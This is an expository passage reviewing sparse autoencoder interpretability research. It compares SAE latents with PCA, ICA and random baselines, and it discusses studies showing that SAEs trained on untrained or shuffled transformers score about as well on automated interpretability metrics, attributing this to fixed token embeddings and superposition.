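The methods also differ in how they turn a direction into an activation, which may be unfair to the baselines. Projections on a random direction are close to Gaussian, so if negative values are set to zero, the direction is active on about half of all tokens, or 32 in a 64-token fragment. An SAE latent also has a bias, which Cunningham and colleagues say is always negative in practice, so it is active only when the projection exceeds a positive threshold. If that threshold were two standard deviations, a Gaussian projection would exceed it on 2.3% of tokens, or one or two in the fragment.

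This matters even when the direction and the description are both right. Suppose a direction responds to apostrophes and picks up some noise from other features. The table gives made-up projections on ten tokens.

| Tokens | Projection | Activation, cut at 0 | Activation, cut at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 apostrophes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 other tokens | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 other tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 other tokens | −1 | 0 | 0 |
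| 2 other tokens | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A simulator given the description "apostrophes" predicts the same high value on the two apostrophes and 0 elsewhere. Changing only the threshold, from 0 to 2, raises the correlation between these predictions and the activations from 0.77 to 1.

To check whether this explained their result, Cunningham and colleagues gave PCA and ICA a similar advantage. For each token they kept only the K directions with the largest activations and set the others to zero. K was the average number of active latents in an SAE with 512 latents trained on the same layer. The change removed at most a small fraction of the SAE's lead.

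The group's earlier experiments on the MLP neurons in layer 1 of Pythia-70M support the same conclusion. Adding a negative bias to random directions did not noticeably improve their scores on mixed fragments. SAE latents without their bias still scored higher than both random directions and neurons on that measure, so the SAE had found better directions. But removing the bias made the latents essentially useless for predicting activations on random fragments.

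The top-K control is weaker than it looks because it ranks directions against each other. Unless the projections are rescaled first, a principal component with very high variance will be among the K largest on most tokens, so it can remain dense. A closer test would give each direction its own threshold, set to match the firing rate of an SAE latent.

The SAE's nonlinear threshold also removes interference between overlapping features, so it is not purely an unfair advantage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two sparse features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A fair comparison should therefore give every method a good threshold rather than remove the SAE's, which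 is part of what makes it work.

### Why heavy tails go with higher scores

ICA was probably the best baseline because it searches for directions whose projections have heavy tails, meaning they are usually small and occasionally very large. Cunningham and colleagues argue that interference from many other features should be roughly Gaussian in total, so a direction that carries a real feature should have heavier tails. They tested this by correlating their latents' interpretability scores with the shape of each latent's activation distribution.

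The text of their paper gives correlations of 0.19 for skew (how lopsided the distribution is) and 0.24 for kurtosis, but the table gives 0.20 and 0.15, so it is unclear which correlates more strongly with the scores. Either way the relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. The table also gives a correlation of 0.02 for variance. That figure comes from SAE latents, so it does not directly test principal components, but it gives no reason to expect that high variance makes a direction readable.

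*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) offers an explanation for the link with kurtosis. Liu and Han fitted ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and measured how much of the preceding text each component needs. They cut the text to the target token alone, then to the last two tokens, and so on up to 11, and recorded the shortest stretch on which the component kept its sign and stayed among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. A unit that responds to one word or short phrase is easy to describe from a few examples because each one shows the trigger. A unit that depends on something twenty tokens earlier is harder to describe, even if it is just as consistent. Auto-interpretability scores may therefore reward units for depending only on nearby text as well as for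 being meaningful.

### A stronger version of ICA

Liu and Han also argue that the 2023 comparison underrated ICA. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard CPU implementation, and such implementations work poorly on language model activations because a few tokens have very large vectors. On a million activations from GPT-2 Small, ICA met the usual convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. It converged in 10 layers when Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to the same length and required only 95% of the components to converge.

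Annotators gave high-confidence labels to 127 of 150 sampled ICA components, 50 from each of the three models. A second annotator then wrote new prompts that should and should not activate each component, and 121 labels held up fully and 6 in part. One GPT-2 component has an absolute score of about 22 on "after" in "after I finished my homework", and about 1 if "when" replaces it. Writing new prompts is a much better test than reading the top ten examples, which made BERT's random directions look meaningful. But the audit did not test random directions or SAE latents the same way, so it shows that ICA components are readable but not that they are more readable than either alternative.

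Sparse probing, a test from SAEBench, trains a classifier on only the few units whose activations differ most between texts with and without some property, such as a news topic. On this test, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. A second test switches off the units most associated with one class of text and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. ICA did better than the SAEs when the number of units was small or moderate, and the SAEs caught up as it grew. Liu and Han warn against relying on this second test alone, because its results depend heavily on the settings.

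The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, and *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* notes that in word embeddings only one side of a component is usually interpretable. A baseline that sets all negative values to zero could therefore discard the interpretable half of many components and make the comparison unfair. In the benchmarks, Liu and Han avoided this by treating the positive and negative sides as separate units.

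The simulation scoring was not repeated on Pythia-70M, so we cannot say how much a better ICA would reduce the SAE's early lead. ICA can probably do better than the tie at layer 4 suggests. It still yields at most d components, so it cannot match the range of a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents.

### What principal components capture

In the group's earlier experiments on the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, about the first 30 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, while the rest were not noticeably more interpretable than neurons. The experiments scored between 40 and 150 units per method, and for PCA these were the components with the most variance, so the average PCA score was probably higher than a random sample of components would have given. The drop in interpretability after the leading components fits how PCA works. A few broad properties of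 text may account for much of the variance and line up with the leading components, but each later component has to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, whatever the model's features look like.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component of the residual stream held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Leaving out the first position cut the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

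PCA is a useful check on explained variance. In GPT-2 the first component holds 97% of the variance, so a dictionary with that single direction would score 0.97, and an SAE that scores 0.99 is only 0.02 better. Delisle and Tan therefore measure the error on everything outside the first component. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

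Sparse dictionaries beat PCA on this stricter measure. When Delisle and Tan let each method use 64 numbers per token, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better than both 64 fixed principal components and an adaptive 64-component version of PCA. The SAEs still left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

PCA handles the first principal component better than a TopK SAE does, because the component is well defined and the SAE can reconstruct it in many different ways. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models, an average of more than 43 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. They then removed the first component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top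 50 with a match from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. In this case, PCA is more useful combined with an SAE than as an alternative to one.

Karvonen and colleagues also included PCA in SAEBench, fitting it to 200 million activations and treating every component as a latent. This gives perfect reconstruction but an L0 close to the full width of the stream, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. On auto-interpretability, the public Gemma Scope SAEs clearly beat principal components, MLP neurons and residual axes. But the threshold problem applies here too, because a principal component is nonzero on almost every token and so is inactive in hardly any of the passages shown to the judge.

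In sparse probing, the SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially when the classifier could use five units instead of one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at concepts that need several latents. The lead may also have grown because the test uses labelled examples to pick the best units, and their SAEs had about 65,000 latents to pick from, against 2,304 principal components. The ICA results suggest that the number of units is not the only factor, since smaller SAE dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B scored below ICA on the same test.

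### Changing the model's answer

Every readability score so far depends on when a unit fires. Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether their directions affect the model's behavior, using a task called indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". A second prompt replaces Bob with another name, such as Vanessa.

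They ran Pythia-410M on the second sentence and saved each latent's activation at every token. Then they ran the first sentence and, at layer 11 of 24, edited the residual vector x at each position:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

The sum runs over a chosen set of latents. For latent j, cⱼ is the activation on the first sentence, c̄ⱼ is the saved activation from the second, and fⱼ is the decoder direction. The edit moves the chosen latents to the values they would have had with the other name and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. They measured success by the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the edit and its predictions on the second sentence, which is zero when the two are identical. They made the same edit with principal components.

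An automated search, run separately for each method on 50 examples, ranked the units by how useful it was to edit them. To reach the same divergence, the SAE needed fewer latents than PCA needed components, and its edits were smaller. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit probably comes from sparsity rather than from using an autoencoder.

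PCA does better with all its components, since it can then reproduce the second sentence's activations exactly and bring the divergence to zero. The SAE cannot, because its reconstruction is imperfect, and dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty have a higher minimum divergence.

This is better evidence that SAE latents pick out something the model uses than a readability score would be, because it depends on the decoder directions and the model's output. But it covers only one simple task and includes only one of the three baselines, PCA. ICA would have been the more interesting comparison, since its readability came close to that of the SAE latents.

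### The same activations and the same text

SAE latents beat random directions and principal components on most of these tests, but their advantage over ICA is much less clear. Even if SAE latents clearly beat all three, the tests would not show where the interpretable structure comes from, because every method starts from the activations of the same trained model on the same text.

The token embedding puts the apostrophe's identity into the residual stream before the first layer. Even random embeddings would give each token its own direction. A sparse method could find that direction, while a principal component would usually blend it with many others. The SAE would then outperform PCA, and its apostrophe latent would be easy to describe, but the latent would not reflect anything the model had learned. To find out how much of the readability depends on learning, researchers have to keep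 the SAE and change the transformer.

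## Dictionaries trained on shuffled or untrained transformers

Researchers can train an SAE on an untrained transformer, using the same text and settings as for a trained one. Researchers who study image classifiers had already tested their own tools this way.

### Sanity checks for image classifiers

A saliency map shades each pixel of an image according to how much it supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. Researchers often chose between methods for making these maps by how convincing the results looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) instead tested each method by comparing its maps for a trained network with its maps for a network that had the same architecture but random weights. The random network has not learned to recognize anything, so a method that explains what the trained network learned should produce clearly different maps for the two.

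The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for a class changes with each pixel. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different explanation. Guided Backpropagation also computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back from the output to the image.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, one block at a time, starting at the output. The gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when the entire network was random. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a model or training data.

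With another method, integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the signed values of the new and original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But in the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after many blocks had been randomized, so someone checking by eye would probably have missed the change.

The outcome of such a test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments on images that contain two objects, with one model trained to recognize the first and another trained to recognize the second. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this test. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps were visibly different from those for a random network. Similar results for a trained and a random network can therefore mean that the method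 ignores what the network learned, but they can also mean that the test was poorly suited to detecting it.

### Ways to remove what a transformer learned

A transformer's weights hold everything it has learned, so a natural null model is the same architecture with different weights. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the trained weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used three other kinds of random weights and added a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces the input with noise.

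| Variant | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Every individual value in each weight matrix | The arrangement of those values |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | The mean and variance of each weight matrix | The individual values and their arrangement, including the learned token embeddings |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The trained embedding and unembedding matrices, and the mean and variance of the others | What the attention and MLP layers learned |
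| Step-0 | The weights that the model had at initialization | Everything that training did, including changes in the scale of the weights |
| Noise control | All the trained weights | Any connection between a token and its input vector |

A small example shows the difference between shuffling a trained matrix and re-randomizing it. Suppose training has produced a matrix with rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (3, 0, −3). It maps an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁ − x₃)(1, 2, 3), so the output doesn't depend on x₂ and always lies along one direction. One possible shuffle has rows (0, 3, −1), (−2, 0, 1) and (2, −3, 0). It contains the same nine numbers, but it maps (0, 1, 0) to (3, 0, −3), while the trained matrix maps that input to zero. Re-randomizing draws nine new numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3.1, the mean and variance of the original entries. This removes the three exact zeros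 as well as the pattern in how the entries were arranged.

Some pairs of variants differ in only one respect, which helps identify what causes a difference in scores. The two re-randomized models differ only in whether they keep the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. The unembedding matrix acts after the last layer and cannot affect the activations that an SAE receives, so any difference between the two must come from the embeddings. The step-0 model and the fully re-randomized model both have random weights throughout, but the re-randomized weights have the scale of the trained weights.

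In every variant except the noise control, a token has the same input vector each time it occurs, even if that vector is random. The noise control draws a new vector from a standard Gaussian for every occurrence, so the activations contain no information about which token occurred. Heap and colleagues expected descriptions of this variant's latents to score no better than chance. The control therefore provides a floor for the scoring procedure and does not measure the effect of training.

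### A shuffled one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues first used such a baseline for SAEs in 2023. To check that their readable latents did not come from the text alone, they shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's MLP activations. Shuffling preserves the exact distribution of individual weights, so any difference between the two sets of latents has to come from how training arranged the weights.

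Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as LaTeX or computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens in the text can account for. This judgment rests on their own reading of the latents, which they published so that others could check.

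In the automated scoring in their appendix, however, Claude wrote descriptions of the latents and predicted activations from them, and the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Human scoring still favored the trained model.

The median was misleading because the shuffled model's latents fell into two different groups. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled model had more of these latents than the trained model. Its single-token latents were also purer, often firing on the same token even at their weakest activations, which makes them trivial to describe and predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as neurons.

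The test probably added to the advantage of single-token latents. Claude had to predict activations on 60 passages, 20 of which contained the latent's strongest tokens in other contexts. If a latent fires on "the" only in texts about machine learning, its description has to rule out "the" everywhere else. A latent that fires on every "nature" is easier to describe, because naming the word is enough in any context.

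Up to 3 of the 14 points in the human scoring rubric depend on whether the next tokens that a latent promotes fit its interpretation. In a shuffled model these tokens are arbitrary, so even a perfectly clean single-token latent could score only 11, below the median of 12 for the trained latents' activation intervals. Part of the human preference for the trained model therefore reflects its latents' effect on the output. The rest comes mostly from the group of shuffled latents that scored 0, as the typical neuron did.

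Claude's median accuracy at predicting which tokens a latent promotes was 50% for the shuffled model, no better than guessing, and 74% for the trained model. Bricken and colleagues consider this kind of evidence especially informative because the SAE learns only from activations, not from how the rest of the model uses them. If a latent promotes tokens that fit the description of when it fires, that agreement must come from the transformer.

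### Untrained Pythia models

Heap and colleagues ran a much larger test on the Pythia models, whose developers also released the weights from before training. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model, the two re-randomized models, the step-0 model and the noise control. The SAEs covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B.

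All the SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and an expansion factor of 64, which gives 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open dataset of web text and other material. Heap and colleagues then picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. They used a four-bit quantized version of Llama-3.1-70B to write the descriptions and to judge the fuzzing test, which they scored by AUROC.

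In many settings, latents from untrained models scored about as well as those from trained models, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and untrained models was wider for small models than for large ones. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. Fuzzing scores rose with model size for every variant except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger models had larger SAEs, in which each latent can be more specific.

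The average scores appear only as curves in figures, with no table of exact gaps. However, scores are printed for individual latents from Pythia-6.9B, including two randomly sampled latents at each of eight layers. The averages of these printed scores are as follows.

| Variant of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0 to 12 (8 latents) | Layers 16 to 28 (8 latents) | All 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
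| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The standard error of an average over 16 such latents is about 0.03, so the trained and re-randomized models are indistinguishable here, but the control is far below them. The trained model's decline in later layers also appears in the curves for all 100 latents.

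A trained model can lose points when a latent that seems readable gets a poor description. In layer 28 of the trained model, the five printed passages for one latent are all about the company Procter & Gamble. A person would find that easy to name, but Llama described the latent as short fragments of words, and the description scored 0.71. In the same layer of the model that kept its trained embeddings, one latent fires on the ampersand, and its description scored a perfect 1.0.

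Some high scores are just as hard to trust. A latent in layer 16 of the fully re-randomized model fires on "cou" in all five of its printed passages, in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". Llama described it as polite expressions of gratitude, yet the description scored 0.95. The latent may fire on other tokens in passages that the paper does not show. Alternatively, a judge that sees several passages at once may answer "yes" because the same letters are marked repeatedly, without relying on the description. If so, fuzzing would favor single-token latents even more than it seems to.

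### Reconstruction and loss recovered

The untrained models resembled the trained model in readability, and they were also much closer to it than to the control on explained variance and similar measures of reconstruction. The control's explained variance was often far lower, and its reconstruction error tended to grow from layer to layer while the other variants' errors shrank.

The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomizing preserves the scale of the trained weights, which affects how activations grow through the layers. A step-0 model may therefore differ from a trained one partly in scale, and someone who used only that baseline could mistake this difference for an effect of learned structure.

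Loss recovered is the exception, since it is not meaningful for an untrained model. A trained model predicts far better with its activations intact than with them set to zero. Suppose its loss is 2.5 with intact activations, 10.5 with zeros and 2.9 with the SAE's reconstruction. Loss recovered is then (10.5 − 2.9) ÷ (10.5 − 2.5) = 0.95. If the loss with the reconstruction were 0.1 higher, the score would fall only to about 0.94.

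An untrained model's predictions are close to chance whatever its activations are. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Suppose the loss is 10.9 with intact activations, 10.8 with zeros and 10.85 with the reconstruction. The score is then (10.8 − 10.85) ÷ (10.8 − 10.9) = 0.5. If the loss with the reconstruction rises to 10.95, the score rises to 1.5, so a worse reconstruction gets a better score. This happens because the denominator is a tiny difference between the losses of two bad predictions and can be negative, as it is here. Heap and colleagues therefore regard this score as meaningful only for the trained variant.

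### Robustness checks

SAEs might score the same on trained and randomized transformers because they had too little data to find what the trained model had learned. Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with a billion tokens, ten times the original amount, and got qualitatively the same results. They also trained some SAEs for Pythia-1B on only a million tokens. Reconstruction became much worse and readability dropped sharply in the later layers, so severe undertraining of the SAE does affect the readability score.

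They repeated the Pythia-70M measurements with five random seeds to estimate the uncertainty. On Pythia-160M they varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128 and used either 16 or 32 active latents, and the ordering of the variants stayed the same. They report these checks, like the main results, in plots without tables of numbers.

One check used a very small SAE on Pythia-1B, with an expansion factor of 2 and only four active latents per token. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than with the default settings, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar to those of the default SAEs on both trained and randomized models. The auto-interpretability score was therefore insensitive both to a large difference in SAE quality and to whether the model was trained. This makes sense because the score averages over individual latents, and a small dictionary can consist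 of readable latents while leaving out most of the activation.

These checks support the tie across SAE settings, but all the transformers come from one family, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters. Each variant took about an hour on one data-center GPU for Pythia-70M and about 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B, so adding one null model roughly doubles the compute for a study that would otherwise use only the trained model.

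### Individual latents and average scores

The two studies' automated scores agree reasonably well, although Bricken and colleagues concluded that training adds structure and Heap and colleagues found that trained and untrained models score alike. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the shuffled one-layer model scored at least as well as the trained one. They could tell the models apart only by reading the latents, separating out the single-token ones or looking at the output. An average score over 100 latents includes none of these checks. Heap and colleagues' latent-by-latent analysis also suggests that untrained models mostly yield latents tied to one or very few tokens.

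Other differences between the studies may have contributed. Bricken and colleagues used MLP activations, whereas the residual stream still contains the token's embedding, so an SAE can probably find single-token latents there more easily. Their main dictionary had only 4,096 latents, and their simulation test required predicting an activation level for every token, while the fuzzing test requires only a yes or no.

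The effect of model size is harder to fit into this account. Heap and colleagues saw the gap in auto-interpretability scores between trained and untrained models narrow as the models grew. If the scores mainly reflected what a model had learned, the gap should widen, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters has learned far more about language than one with 70 million. The larger SAEs are one possible reason, since more latents make it easier to give each common token its own latent. The trained model may also lose its advantage because latents that depend on context are harder to describe, as in the Procter & Gamble example. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the SAE always grew with the model.

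### Later tests with untrained models

Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller version of the comparison with SAEBench. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of both the trained and step-0 versions of Pythia-1B, using 100 million tokens. The trained model's SAE was only slightly better on auto-interpretability, but SAEBench's test uses an unbalanced mix of passages that leaves little room for a larger difference.

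The trained model was clearly better on two tests that use labelled text. One was sparse probing. The other tried to remove an unwanted association that a classifier had learned, such as gender in a classifier of professions, by switching off a few latents. But the trained model did worse on a test that switched off the latents for one class of text and checked whether the classifiers for other classes were unaffected. This partial replication therefore supports the near-tie on readability, but also shows the result depends on the test.

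*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares authors with Heap and colleagues' study, tested a different measure on re-randomized transformers. The method trains SAEs on an MLP's input and output and examines the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output latent depends on each input latent. The Jacobian was substantially sparser for trained transformers than for re-randomized ones, even with ordinary SAEs. SAE results can therefore differ between trained and untrained models when the measure concerns what the model computes.

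### From a claim about SAEs to a claim about metrics

Heap and colleagues changed their main claim between versions of their paper. In the January 2025 version, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into the computational structure that a model learns. In the January 2026 revision for ICLR, retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they say they do not claim that SAEs miss learned structure. They now argue that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features that matter to the model's computation. They recommend that researchers routinely report randomized baselines and develop measures of how abstract a latent is.

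The narrower claim fits the evidence better. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves, so a saliency method failed if it produced the same map for a trained and a random network. Heap and colleagues mainly compared scores, and two very different dictionaries can get the same score. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, for example, a latent in layer 4 fires on the word "papers", whether the text is about abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. In the trained model, the passages that most strongly activate a latent in layer 8 all have "Development" in the phrase "Economic Development". A language model can describe either latent in a few words, but only the trained model's latent appears to depend on the preceding word.

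## Why an untrained transformer yields readable latents

An untrained transformer has a latent for "papers" because the word starts from the same vector every time it occurs. The embedding matrix has one row for each vocabulary item. These rows are random before training, but they don't change from one sentence to the next, and the residual stream carries them through every layer.

### One vector per word

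An MLP's output at each position depends only on the vector it receives there, so only attention can bring in information from other words. If the random attention scores are all small, a head spreads its weight about evenly over the preceding positions and adds something like an average of their vectors. An average of 50 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.14, because they mostly cancel out. If a word's own vector has length 1 and one attention layer adds such an average, the word's vectors in two unrelated passages still have a cosine of about 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

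The vectors for different words stay far apart. Two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B typically have a cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4,096), and even the closest of 50,000 other words would reach only about 0.07. A latent whose encoder row points along the vector for "trainers", with a threshold of 0.3, would therefore fire only on that word. If its decoder direction is the same vector, the latent also reconstructs most of the activation. A word that makes up one token in a thousand appears 100,000 times in 100 million training tokens, so learning its vector cuts the SAE's loss considerably.

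Heap and colleagues show one such latent from layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B at step 0. The three passages that activate it most strongly are about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. The active word in each is "trainers", with nearly equal activations of 13.13, 13.06 and 13.00. Other latents show how the score depends on the description Llama wrote.

| Token | Model variant and layer | Where the token occurs | Llama's description | Fuzzing score |
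|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | Step-0, layer 28 | "44-year-old", "Bartholdy", "Euromold" | The token "old", indicating age | 0.97 |
| record | Re-randomized, excluding embeddings, layer 16 | Publication records, record output, recording history | The token "record" | 0.97 |
| vegetables | Re-randomized, including embeddings, layer 24 | Recipes and diet advice | The word "vegetables" | 0.96 |
| Christie | Step-0, layer 20 | A governor, an actress, a hospital | A prepared food or a surname | 0.80 |
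| blind | Re-randomized, excluding embeddings, layer 16 | Blind marking, blind people, a naturalist's blind | Nouns of various kinds | 0.67 |

The first three descriptions name the token and score well, even though "indicating age" is wrong for "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". The last two latents are just as consistent, but their descriptions leave the token out. These are selected examples, and a description can score well without naming the right token. One latent fires on the ending of "undaunted" and "haunted", and its description names the letters "ol", yet it scored 0.93. Across all the sampled latents of the randomized Pythia-6.9B models, however, latents whose activation was spread more widely over different tokens tended to score lower.

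The noise control, in which a word has no fixed vector, scores at chance, which supports this account. These latents seem to be readable only if each word has a consistent vector.

Heap and colleagues note that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language models behave differently because language is already sparse in a way that corresponds to meaning. "Serendipitous" is a rare word with its own meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or tied to any one token. If so, trained and untrained language models give similar results partly because of the text they process.

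### Counting latents against words

The gap between trained and untrained models might be wider for small models because their SAEs have fewer latents. Heap and colleagues do not propose this explanation, but it can be partly tested with their data. The Pythia vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000 latents, or five per token, while the SAE for Pythia-70M has only about 33,000, or two for every three tokens. In the smaller SAE, some words would have to share a latent, and a latent shared by unrelated words is harder to describe. If this is the cause, a larger SAE should narrow the gap.

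The sweeps of dictionary size don't support this. On Pythia-160M, the dictionaries ranged from 12,288 to 98,304 latents, a quarter of the vocabulary size to almost twice it, and the order of the variants didn't change. Even the very small SAE for Pythia-1B, with one latent for every twelve tokens, matched the full-size SAEs on readability. A word without a latent doesn't lower the average score, so a small dictionary can concentrate on common words.

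Crowding is another possibility. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.044, and the closest of 50,000 other words would reach about 0.19 instead of 0.07. A latent for one word would then activate more easily on another, especially after several layers have added context. This is also a conjecture, because the sweeps do not vary the width of the residual stream and so cannot test it.

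### Random weights preserve superposition

Heap and colleagues discuss two more general hypotheses. One is that the input already has the kind of structure SAEs are designed to find, and random weights largely preserve it.

Token identity is the simplest case. The current token can be written as a list of 50,000 numbers, with a 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. This list is as sparse as possible, and the embedding matrix compresses it into a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, which is superposition. In *jake mendel's shortform*, a series of forum posts, Mendel also observes that the rows of the embedding matrix are already one known sparse basis for the activations. Mendel finds this basis unsatisfactory for a trained model because training adds information to the embeddings beyond token identity, whereas an untrained model's embeddings contain only token identity.

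For a linear layer, the argument takes one line. Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of a few directions plus noise:

x = Dz + ε

Here z is a list of mostly small values with a few large ones, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and ε is Gaussian noise. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The new vector has the same form as the old one, with the same values in z but different directions and noise. For example, a feature with the direction (1, 1) and the value 2 contributes (2, 2) to x. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) turns the direction into (3, 2) and the contribution into (6, 4), which is still 2 times the feature's new direction.

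The equation holds for any W, but an SAE can recover z only if W keeps the directions apart. If W sent every input to a single line, all the columns of WD would be parallel. Large random matrices rarely do this because they roughly preserve lengths and angles, so nearly perpendicular directions stay nearly perpendicular.

A transformer also has nonlinear layers, which the derivation doesn't cover. Heap and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 samples of three sparse features, projected them into two dimensions, and passed them through a random two-layer MLP with ReLU. When they mapped the outputs back to three dimensions, the points still lay along separate arms, with fewer between the arms than before. The random MLP seemed to preserve and sharpen the structure, but this is only one small example.

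### Random layers can make data look sparser

The sharpening suggests the other hypothesis, that random networks amplify superposition or even introduce it into data that had none. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data using a method from *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 report by the AI company Conjecture. They placed 512 feature directions at random in 256 dimensions and made about five features active in each sample. Some features were more common than others, and their activations were correlated, as one would expect in real data.

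Because the true directions are known, we can check whether an SAE finds them. The score is the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any decoder direction, averaged over all the true directions. SAEs trained on this data scored close to the maximum of 1 as long as they had enough latents and the L1 penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. In Conjecture's original experiments, the suitable penalties spanned almost a factor of ten.

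This check doesn't work on the output of a random MLP, because nobody knows the true directions there. Heap and colleagues instead measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given explained variance. They treated an easy trade-off between the two as a sign of superposition. They trained SAEs on the toy data and on the output of an untrained two-layer MLP given that data. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation.

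Before the MLP, the toy data allowed much sparser reconstructions than the noise did, but after the MLP the difference was much smaller. The outputs had fairly sparse reconstructions whether or not the input had structure, which supports the idea that a random MLP can introduce apparent superposition. This is probably because an MLP's output is a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, and ReLU sets about half of the neurons to zero on random input. The output therefore has the form Dz even when the input is noise.

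Heap and colleagues repeated the test on real word vectors from GloVe, a pretrained set covering 400,000 words and built from how often words occur near each other. The GloVe vectors could be reconstructed more sparsely than matching noise, but the difference was smaller than for the toy data, so they showed weaker signs of superposition. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a random MLP again improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

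The GloVe test leaves out repetition, which probably matters a great deal in a transformer. Each word occurs only once in the GloVe data, whereas an SAE trained on running text receives nearly the same vector many times for a common word. The SAE can learn that vector whether or not the word vectors share any deeper sparse structure.

Heap and colleagues leave open which hypothesis matters more for their main results. The noise control is some evidence for preservation, at least for readability. The layers may well add sparse structure to the noise, but nobody can describe that structure because it doesn't follow the words. The control's reconstruction error also grows with depth, which is the opposite of what Heap and colleagues expected if the layers were making noise sparser. This evidence is indirect because the control uses trained weights. Amplification could still help explain why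 SAEs reconstruct untrained models so well, and it could make the word latents cleaner.

### Single-token latents in trained models

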